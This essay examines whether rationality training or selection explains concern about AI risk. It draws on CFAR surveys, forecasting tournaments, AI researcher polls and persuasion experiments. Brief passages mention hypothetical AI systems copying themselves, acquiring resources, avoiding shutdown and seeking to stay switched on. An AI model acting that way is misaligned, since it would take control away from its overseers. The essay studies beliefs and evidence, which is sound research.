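The 2015 study was much larger but had no control group. Between February 2014 and April 2015, 196 people filled in a survey about a week before attending a four-day workshop, and 135 of them filled in another about a year later. The table shows some of the changes, measured in standard deviations, with positive numbers for improvements.

| Measure | Change | Less than a 5% chance of a fluke? |
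|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Growth mindset | 0.07 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 | No |

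The gain in conscientiousness would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 59th. If the workshop caused the gain, that is a respectable result for four days.

The two largest gains, in planning for obstacles and treating emotions as useful information, are also among the most doubtful, because CFAR teaches both and the survey relied on participants' own reports. Keys warns that participants may have learned which answers sound good. Someone could leave a workshop convinced that planning for obstacles is wise and rate herself higher a year later without planning any more than before.

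People also change in a year without training. The participants' average age was 27, and the share in a romantic relationship rose from 58% to 67%. That increase seems to account for most of the rise in their satisfaction with their love lives, and some of them would surely have found partners anyway.

Keys doubts that growing up explains most of the results. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at this age. The time between the two surveys ranged from about six months to a year and a half, and those who waited longer had improved no more than the others.

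Neither point rules out that people sign up at an unusual time in their lives. Someone who enrols because she feels stuck will probably feel less stuck a year later, with or without a workshop. Keys asked five CFAR staff members whether participants tended to arrive at a high or low point. On a scale from −10 for low to 10 for high, the answers ranged from −4 to 3, with an average of 0.4. These were guesses, since the staff hadn't known the participants at other times.

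The 61 people who didn't answer the second survey are less of a worry. If none of them had changed, the true effects would be 69% as large as the reported ones. CFAR kept following up with people from the last two workshops until 88% had replied, and that group's average improvement was the same as the whole sample's.

Even a real improvement might have little to do with the lessons. Keys counts anything that resulted from attending as an effect of the workshop, including a new friend or a changed self-image. Personality can also change without training in reasoning. Roberts (2017) reviewed 207 studies of interventions, including therapy, and found an average change in personality traits of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks. CFAR's gains in conscientiousness and emotional stability are plausible given that figure, but people who become calmer and better organised don't necessarily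 become better judges of evidence.

### What the 2015 study found about bias

Keys writes that participants' "epistemics", meaning how they form beliefs, were not a focus of the study. The survey did include four short tests of reasoning. Because a test is easier the second time, half of the participants took each one before the workshop and the other half took it afterwards. This halved the number of responses at each point and made it impossible to compare a participant's results on the same test before and after the workshop.

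On three of the tests, participants as a whole showed no detectable bias, so those tests could not have detected a reduction in it. The three tests measured calibration (how well people's confidence matches their accuracy), anchoring on an irrelevant number, and sensitivity to how a choice is worded.

The fourth was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell, because they aren't told whether Anne is married.

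Before the workshop, 34% of participants got this right, and afterwards 43% did. With about 60 people in each group, the true change could plausibly have been anywhere from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26. The study therefore gives no evidence that the workshops failed to improve reasoning, and very little evidence that they improved it.

The study does document a small case of selection at entry. People with a growth mindset, the belief that people can change their abilities and character, were probably likelier to sign up for CFAR workshops. In LessWrong's 2013 survey, workshop alumni scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on growth mindset than people who hadn't attended. That gap could be a benefit of attending, but the 2015 participants averaged 3.04 on a four-point scale before their workshop, already above the alumni average of 2.86 in 2013, and their scores barely changed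 in the following year. Keys is cautious about this because the 2015 result is also compatible with a true gain of 0.21 standard deviations.

### How LessWrong's readers did on tests of bias

Five questions that CFAR added to LessWrong's 2012 survey provide better evidence of a skill. About 1,100 people answered at least one. CFAR ranked them by attachment to the site, a measure that combined karma, reading of the Sequences, time in the community, site use and meetup attendance, and compared the top third with the bottom third. The table shows the percentage of each group who chose the answer that CFAR associated with less bias.

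| Question | Earlier studies | Least attached | Most attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| $55 today or $75 in 60 days? | About 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Which hospital has more days when over 60% of babies are girls? | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| Which of three migraine drugs is best? | Not known | 44% | 57% |

The hospital question tests whether people know that small samples vary more, so the right answer is the smaller hospital. The migraine question included a drug plainly worse than one of the others, because such an option tends to make the one it resembles look better. Readers argued about whether that question had a right answer.

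The fifth question tested anchoring. Respondents generated a random number up to 999, then guessed the height in feet of the tallest redwood. Among Americans, each increase of 100 in the random number went with a guess about 14 feet higher, compared with 55 feet in the original experiment. The comparison is rough because the original experiment made it less obvious that the number was random. The more attached readers were no better than the others at ignoring the number.

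Intelligence explains little of the difference between the groups. After CFAR adjusted for test scores, the gap shrank only from 27 points to 24 on the puzzle about Jack and Anne, and from 18 to 16 on the hospital question. Among the most attached readers, even in the lowest third for intelligence, half got all of the first three questions right, compared with only 26% of the least attached readers.

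A skill effect requires this, so supporters of the skill explanation can fairly cite it. But these people chose how much LessWrong to read, and someone who enjoys puzzles about reasoning may both read more of the site and be good at such puzzles. Regular readers may also recognise standard tricks. CFAR had tried to avoid biases that the site had discussed in detail, though one reader thought the puzzle about Jack and Anne had come up there before.

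Doing well on puzzles may not carry over to ordinary life. One reader who had met many members in person found some of them impressively rational, but thought that about as many others would score very well on the test and still fool themselves about their own affairs. The questions also didn't test for scope neglect, the absurdity heuristic or the habit of imagining that an AI would think like a person, although avoiding these errors is supposed to matter most for reasoning about AI.

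### Calibration in 2011 and 2012

The surveys also tested calibration. When a well-calibrated person says she is 70% sure, she is right about 70% of the time. This skill matters for AI because anyone who estimates the chance of a catastrophe has to express her uncertainty as a number.

In 2011 the survey asked people to date Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica* and to say how confident they were in their answer. Yvain (2012), who ran the survey under that name, later called the results "pretty good". The 2012 survey asked when Thomas Bayes, the clergyman after whom Bayesian statistics is named, was born. An answer within 20 years counted as correct.

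People who were about 50% sure were right 17% of the time. Among all respondents, the average confidence was 34%, but only about 16% were right. Yvain hoped that newcomers had worsened the results, so he separately checked about 210 people with at least two years in the community and at least 100 karma. They did just as badly. He called the results "atrocious" and asked what members were doing on the site if they hadn't learned to avoid the bias easiest to measure and train away.

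That may be too harsh. A commenter on *2012 Survey Results* explained that almost any group will seem overconfident on a question that is harder than it looks, and underconfident on one that is easier than it looks. Researchers need a pool of questions so that these errors average out. Bayes was born in 1701, and the median guess was 1780. Yvain suspected that people guessed too late because Bayesian statistics seems modern. A thousand people who make the same reasonable mistake provide little more information about calibration than one person does.

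The same objection applies to the good result in 2011, which may have come from an easy question. So we can't tell from the two surveys whether LessWrong's readers were well calibrated, or whether they got worse. The 2012 respondents had some idea of what they knew, since the 23 people who were at least 95% sure were right 86% of the time. Still, the veterans' poor showing is evidence against the claim that two years on the site reliably cures overconfidence.

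### What training has achieved elsewhere

Researchers with more money and larger samples have improved people's reasoning. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues published two experiments in which people either played a computer game or watched a video about common biases. The experiments covered six biases, including anchoring and the tendency to look for evidence that confirms one's beliefs. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by about 19% at both points. People also improved on kinds of problems the training hadn't covered.

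The games gave players practice and personal feedback, which probably explains why they worked better than the videos. Someone who only reads the Sequences gets neither, and Yudkowsky regretted not having worked out how readers could practise. CFAR's workshops do include practice, so the games are better evidence for what a workshop could achieve than for what a book could.

The Good Judgment Project tested something closer to predicting the future of AI. It recruited volunteers to forecast world events, such as elections and wars, in tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, and gave some of them less than an hour of training in probability and common biases. Even this brief training produced a modest gain. Over four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of the untrained. A 10% improvement would turn a score of 0.30 into 0.27.

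It is uncertain how far the tournament results extend to AI. The organisers could score those forecasts because the answers arrived soon enough, but nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in the same way.

In other fields, practicing one task doesn't always improve related skills. *Does Self-Control Improve With Practice?* found that six weeks of exercises produced no general improvement in self-control. Reasoning may be different, as the bias games suggest, but this result is a reason not to assume that people who improve at one exercise also improve at everything related to it.

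Measuring reasoning is difficult too. Psychologists gave 1,279 people a survey built from 13 standard bias tasks and found that answers to the different tasks were only weakly correlated. So a person who resists one bias may easily fall for another, and CFAR's four tests could have missed an improvement elsewhere. *The Assessment of Biases in Cognition* describes two equivalent forms of a bias test developed by MITRE, an American research organisation. With such a test, a workshop could avoid CFAR's problem with repeated questions by giving every participant one form beforehand and the other afterwards, then comparing each person's two scores.

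### CFAR's replies, and whether anyone asked about AI

CFAR left out a control group in 2015 mainly because of the cost of finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. It also considered surveying people who had shown an interest but hadn't attended, such as newsletter subscribers and rejected applicants, and decided against it. These people would have differed from the participants, but surveying them would have shown how much interested people change in a year without attending.

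CFAR explained its choice of measures by saying that no test closely matches what it means by rationality. It used personality scales mainly to check that the workshops were doing something. When a reader suggested Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning with patterns, CFAR replied that a person could become brilliant at solving practical problems while her score hardly changed. That is a fair point about Raven's matrices, but if the standard tests miss the benefits, outsiders have to rely on the impressions of CFAR's staff and alumni.

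CFAR resumed its workshops in 2025 after a break, and an attendee cited the 2015 results as a reason for going. In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, the attendee compares the 0.36 gain in work satisfaction to the effect of antidepressants, about 0.3 over placebo. A commenter objected that CFAR's study had no placebo or control group, and the attendee agreed that this made the comparison unsound.

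None of the outcomes in the 2015 study concerned AI. CFAR (2017) examined its own effect on the world, and on AI risk in particular, but it measured careers and donations, not beliefs. It judged that 159 of its 894 alumni were now likely to do substantially more good, partly because of CFAR. This group included 32% of the alumni who had already been involved with rationalists or effective altruists, compared with 14% of those who hadn't.

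CFAR also interviewed some of its most influential alumni and wrote profiles of 22, twelve of whom worked directly on AI safety. All twelve knew about the subject before their first workshop, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. Benya Fallenstein, for example, was doing research with MIRI before attending in July 2013, but couldn't face leaving a PhD programme to work there full time. In a conversation with a CFAR staff member shortly after the workshop, Fallenstein worked out what was wrong with the idea and how to fix it, and made plans to join. The workshop seems to have changed Fallenstein's career without having to persuade Fallenstein that AI safety mattered.

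Some alumni said CFAR had made it easier to take existential risk seriously without feeling overwhelmed. People who can think calmly about a frightening idea may judge it better, so the training could have improved their reasoning. It could also have helped people who were already worried live with the worry. CFAR had not recorded how likely they thought a catastrophe was before and after they attended.

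## People who have the training without the concern, or the concern without the training

If good reasoning leads to worry about AI, good reasoners with no connection to CFAR or LessWrong should worry too. If the worry comes mainly from Yudkowsky's writing and the community around it, most people who have encountered neither should be unworried.

Superforecasters are an obvious group to check because they have excellent records of predicting world events. They put numbers on their uncertainty, look up base rates and revise their estimates when the news changes. The Sequences recommend much the same habits, but superforecasters developed theirs in tournaments where mistakes lowered their scores.

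### Superforecasters and AI specialists in one tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology, estimated the chances of various disasters. Participants made their first estimates alone, then argued about them in teams, at first with people from their own group and later with people from the other. They wrote down their reasons for everyone to read.

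| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

News reports sometimes give only one of these numbers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, for example, says the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI near 3%. That was the specialists' estimate, and the superforecasters' was about an eighth as high.

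The participants with the best records of reasoning about uncertain events were the least worried, which is a problem for the skill explanation. They were still the least worried after about four months of argument with people who disagreed, and the specialists didn't change their views much either.

Still, a 0.38% chance of extinction, multiplied by eight billion people, is about 30 million expected deaths, so someone could accept the superforecasters' estimate and want governments to spend a lot on AI safety.

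The superforecasters may also be worse at this kind of question than at the ones that made their reputation, which were about elections, wars and economic figures and mostly had answers due within about a year. Someone who assumes that the world will change slowly will get most such questions right. That assumption would fail badly for a technology that changed everything in a decade, and a good record on elections wouldn't reveal the weakness.

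The difference in concern between the tournament's experts and superforecasters is hard to interpret because the groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may have been more worried because they knew more about the dangers, because they had worried friends, or because worry had led them to study the dangers.

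The superforecasters heard the arguments from people who believed them and had every chance to ask questions, yet few were persuaded. This also limits what one can claim for a content effect. But a forecaster who has defended an estimate in front of a team has some reason to stick to it that a student reading the Sequences alone does not have.

### What the two sides disagreed about

In 2024 the institute published a smaller follow-up to the tournament, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. All of the worried participants were experts in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

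The two groups spent weeks looking for questions they disagreed on that would be answered before 2030, so that the answers might bring their estimates together. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between their estimates by only about one percentage point.

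The two sides disagreed mainly about how the world works, and less about what AI would do in the next few years. The sceptics thought that large changes usually take a long time and that a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needs very strong evidence. The worried participants thought that an agent more capable than people, with different goals, would probably displace them, as people have displaced other species.

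Better reasoning might not settle the disagreement about AI. Two careful thinkers can follow the evidence for years and still disagree widely if one starts out expecting slow change and the other expects a more capable species to win. Those starting points may come from temperament, education or the company they keep, so rationality groups could be attracting people already inclined to worry about AI, passing the worry on to members, or both.

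The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity in that time, through extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. The worried group gave 40%. Someone who gives a 30% chance isn't dismissing dangerous AI as science fiction. The groups' disagreement about this century seems to be more about how soon things will happen and whether people will have time to correct their mistakes. But the organisers chose the 22 participants for their disagreement, so the results can't show how many other sceptics think this way.

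### Whether the forecasters understood AI

If timing matters this much, the superforecasters' record is awkward, because they underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. The AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

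One bad forecast weakens the argument that the superforecasters must be right about AI because they have been right about other things. It doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since a machine can solve olympiad problems without threatening anyone. The specialists, who were more worried, came closer on this question, but they weren't very accurate either.

The institute has since set up a larger panel that regularly answers questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagree widely. Differences between them account for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

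In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That spring it also asked about the chance of AI killing at least 10% of humanity. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the journalists thought AI would "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remained worryingly high. They considered the institute's surveys the best attempt at an estimate.

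A sceptic who estimates a low risk from AI because she expects slow progress should raise her estimate when progress turns out to be fast, whether or not she has read about rationality.

### AI researchers who had barely thought about it

People who build AI are the largest group to have estimated its risks without any general training in rationality. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. When researchers were asked specifically about this outcome resulting from people losing control of AI, the median was 10%.

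The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and 15% of recipients replied. Worried researchers might still have been keener to take part, especially if they recognised the organisers, who have links to the AI safety community. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines little or very little thought, meaning that the subject had at most come up in conversation a few times. In 2022 the organisers also tried invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in how many people replied.

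So a researcher can give AI a 5% chance of ruining humanity's future without rationality training or much interest in the subject. This could fit the skill explanation if anyone who understands the technology can see the danger, but then the training would add less. If informed outsiders already say 5% or 10%, only a LessWrong reader's additional worry needs explaining.

However, these researchers may not be independent of the rationalists. By 2023 the arguments had reached bestselling books, newspapers and office conversations, and someone could pick up an idea from a colleague without knowing it came from Yudkowsky. The 2016 survey found the same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes when fewer people had heard of MIRI, but Bostrom's book had already been out for two years.

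It is also unclear how seriously to take 5% from someone who has barely considered the question. When researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about extinction from AI, respondents who first saw the odds of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others'. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would have written 0% or 1%. That seems right, but a person can still write 5% to express ignorance and never think about the matter again.

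Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%. A higher estimate is what one would expect if reflection leads people to worry, though the difference of four percentage points is modest. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about AI's effects because they are already concerned.

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports results for 1,580 researchers in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table compares them with the two previous surveys.

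| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Average chance | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |

The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion. People favor round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents change their answers, and the average rose by only about two points. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought their forecasts of powerful AI forward by 13 years, but their estimates of the danger stayed about the same. Expecting AI sooner evidently didn't make the typical researcher expect it to be more dangerous, at least at first.

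Most AI researchers don't share the priorities of LessWrong's most worried members. In 2023, just over half said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio also describes a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still be more concerned about something else.

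Other expert surveys measure a milder belief. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, but the study counted any loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. An expert who expects a very expensive cyberattack would look worried in this study without having any AI-risk belief.

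### Familiarity with the arguments

Experts who know the vocabulary of AI safety tend to be more concerned about AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

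The people least familiar with instrumental convergence were the most likely to agree that the catastrophic risks of AI are "generally overstated." The correlation between familiarity and agreement was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% thought that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

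Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the AI safety research, not because they have considered it and disagree. If he is right, knowing that research makes some experts more concerned. General technical skill doesn't seem to have the same effect, since the more concerned participants were slightly less familiar than others with ordinary machine learning.

But people who are worried about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a fellowship in AI safety, and had presumably applied because they already cared about it. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of respondents, but on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics. A few people who know all the terms and strongly reject the statement could produce much of a correlation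 as weak as −0.23. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and he warns that those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

The test also favours the vocabulary of one tradition. One of its four terms, coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Field took his definition of artificial general intelligence from a MIRI employee. An expert who had worried about AI for years but described her concerns in other terms could therefore score badly. Some respondents seem to have been in roughly this position. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

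Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and it made little difference which passage participants read.

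Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, comparing two passages would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, a remarkable effect for five minutes of reading. The experiment makes it unlikely that a single page converts many experts, but a reader who spends a year on the Sequences meets far more argument and has chosen to keep going.

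### Hinton, Bengio and the wider public

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent people worried about AI, helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI systems. Both became publicly alarmed in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Hinton has since said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, perhaps within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Neither man has any known background in rationality training, so their change of mind suggests that watching the technology improve can make an expert worry without such training.

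Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, but LeCun puts the chance at effectively zero. All three have the same technical background and much the same evidence, so expertise in neural networks can't be enough to produce the worry. By 2023, all three could also have encountered arguments that rationalists had spent years refining.

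Rationalists didn't invent the basic argument for worrying about AI, though. In 1960, nineteen years before Yudkowsky was born, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose had better be quite sure it is the one they really want. Someone who worries about AI today may have got the idea through Yudkowsky or independently of him.

Employees of AI companies are a poorer test. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series. But Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something to say. Members of safety teams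 were over-represented, and some may have chosen that work after reading rationalist writing.

Before a public event at Harvard, the audience was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, in a question adapted from one AI Impacts had put to researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the audience's average answer as 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. Much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend, although the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Some of the audience may also have already read the rationalists. Still, if people who choose to attend a talk can be this much more concerned than researchers, a high average on LessWrong needn't mean that the site persuaded anyone.

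SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults in an October 2025 YouGov poll thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Hardly any of them can have had rationality training. But many probably hadn't thought about the question for long, and "somewhat likely" could mean almost any probability. They were also answering after three years of news about chatbots, so the poll is weak evidence about the people who found Yudkowsky's blog in 2009.

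It does make selection at entry a more plausible explanation for recent arrivals. If 53% of the people who come across the rationalist writings are already worried about AI, and they are six times as likely as the others to stay, they will make up 87% of the community even if no one changes their mind.

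## Studies that could separate the explanations

If people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up rationality training, comparing trained people with untrained ones can't show what the training does. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the training at random. Where they can't, they can look for situations in which something close to chance determined who got the training.

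### A trial with four groups

The most informative trial would separate the effect of reasoning lessons from the effect of arguments about AI. Researchers would recruit people with little exposure to either, ask them how likely an AI catastrophe is, and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would take a reasoning course that never mentions AI, one would read arguments that AI is dangerous, one would do both, and one would do neither. Everyone would answer the question again when the course ends and a year later.

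Because people are assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same share of science fiction fans, and all four are exposed to the same news about AI. The table shows how worry should change, compared with the group that did neither, if only one effect were present.

| | Course only | Arguments only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill effect that needs no arguments about AI | Rises | No change | Rises as much as with the course alone |
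| Skill effect that helps people follow the arguments | No change | Little change | Rises |
| Skill effect that makes people harder to persuade | No change or a fall | Rises | Rises less than with the arguments alone |
| Content effect | No change | Rises | Rises as much as with the arguments alone |
| Community effect or selection at entry | No change | No change | No change |

A skill effect might well appear only in the group that both took the reasoning course and heard the arguments for worrying about AI. Learning not to dismiss strange ideas won't lead people to take these arguments seriously if they never hear them, and people who hear them without that training may dismiss them. A trial of the reasoning course alone could therefore find no effect even if the skill explanation were right.

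The trial can't distinguish a community effect from selection, because it doesn't change who participants spend time with. To test for a community effect, researchers could randomly assign people to discussion groups that read the same material, some led by someone who worries about AI and others by an equally likeable sceptic. A workshop that already splits people into small groups could do this at almost no cost.

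The hardest part would be writing the course. If the researcher keeps Yudkowsky's posts on evolution, a rise in worry might come from their content rather than from improved reasoning. If she cuts them and worry doesn't rise, a supporter of the skill explanation can reply that she removed the best lessons. Participants who enjoy a course based on the Sequences may also look up the author and find his views on AI, so the teacher should have no known opinion on the subject. The trial would then test reasoning courses in general rather than the Sequences.

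The researcher also has to test people's reasoning, because a course that doesn't improve it can't show whether better reasoning raises or lowers concern about AI. The other groups need an activity of the same length, or any change might come from the attention participants receive. Keys thought a placebo wasn't feasible for an intensive four-day workshop, but an online course could have one, such as a course on art history.

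### How many people it would take

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With two equal groups, this takes about 15.7/d² people in each, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 needs about 390 people per group. With unequal groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest effect they can reliably detect is about 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations. CFAR's 2012 trial had 15 people in one group and 17 in the other, so it could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger.

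Detecting an effect that depends on a combination takes far more people. Suppose the four-group trial has N people, with a quarter in each group, and their answers have a standard deviation of σ. To find the average effect of the course, the researcher compares the half who took it with the half who didn't. The variance of that estimate, which measures its random error, is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

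To find out whether the course makes the arguments more persuasive, she works out the effect of the arguments among people who took the course, does the same for everyone else, and subtracts one from the other. This is called an interaction. It uses four averages, each from only a quarter of the people, and their errors add up:

4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N.

Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size, because the variance of the estimate is four times as large. For an effect of 0.2, a study would need about 3,140 people instead of 780. For an interaction of 0.1, it would need about 12,500.

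Asking everyone about AI before the course roughly halves the number of people needed, if their first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7 and the analysis adjusts for the first. But a trial in which 1,600 people take a real course is still large. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* is the registered plan for a survey experiment at Cornell with 1,500 participants, including 250 in each main group. Without adjusting for earlier answers, four groups of 250 could reliably detect an interaction only if it was at least about 0.35 standard deviations.

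### What persuasion experiments have found so far

Several experiments have already tested something like the group that gets only the arguments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest, a set of three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few lines of text, while a control group read none. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. The question mixed up whether AI could cause a disaster with whether it would, so the result only partly concerns belief in AI risk.

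Even so, a few headlines can change people's answers without making anyone a better reasoner. Tone also matters. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes an experiment on 1,200 Americans for an Oxford master's dissertation. Three groups read articles about the same dangers, one written to frighten, one to give hope and one to do both, and a fourth group read nothing. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most, increasing the share who called the risk extremely high from 2% to 9%, though readers found the article less credible. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and a commenter pointed out that with one article per tone, something else about the articles could have caused the difference.

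Arguments had less effect in a poll of about 500 Americans. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that after reading one of eleven short texts, 20% of people raised their estimate of the chance of an AI disaster, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3%. One of the eleven texts was a dummy. The survey introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling. It came third from last at raising estimates, but its overall results were much like those for the real arguments. In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

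A four-group trial would have the same problem. Its result could depend on whether the reading included replies from critics such as Hanson, so the researcher would have to decide in advance what counts as a fair selection. The dummy reading is also worth copying, because it shows how much people's answers change when they have read nothing relevant.

Longer exposure seems to have a larger effect, at least on newcomers. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk at Harvard and then responded to a moderator's objections and the audience's questions for about 45 minutes. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which he co-wrote, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event. The table breaks down the change by how much respondents had already heard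 about the arguments.

| Heard before the event | People | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | −4 |

A content effect would look like this if it wore off as people ran out of new arguments. The fall among experts means little, since only two of the ten changed their answer. More surprisingly, people who knew the arguments well had not arrived more worried than the others. But the event had no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt pressure to agree with him. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed.

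Persuasiveness is a poor guide to whether an argument is sound. In the experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The chatbots could persuade people to believe the theory. A study of AI-risk belief could use the same design, giving some people the case for worrying and others the case against. If reasoning courses work, people who have taken one should respond more to good arguments than to bad ones, whichever side the arguments support.

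*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) came close to testing a lesson and a persuasion attempt together. Participants stated a belief, and a randomly chosen subset then read a short warning. All of them then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds, and stated the belief again. These conditions correspond to two of the four groups, the one with arguments only and the one with both. The warning made people harder to persuade, the opposite of what the skill explanation predicts. But a warning about a chatbot is not a lesson in reasoning, and it might make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

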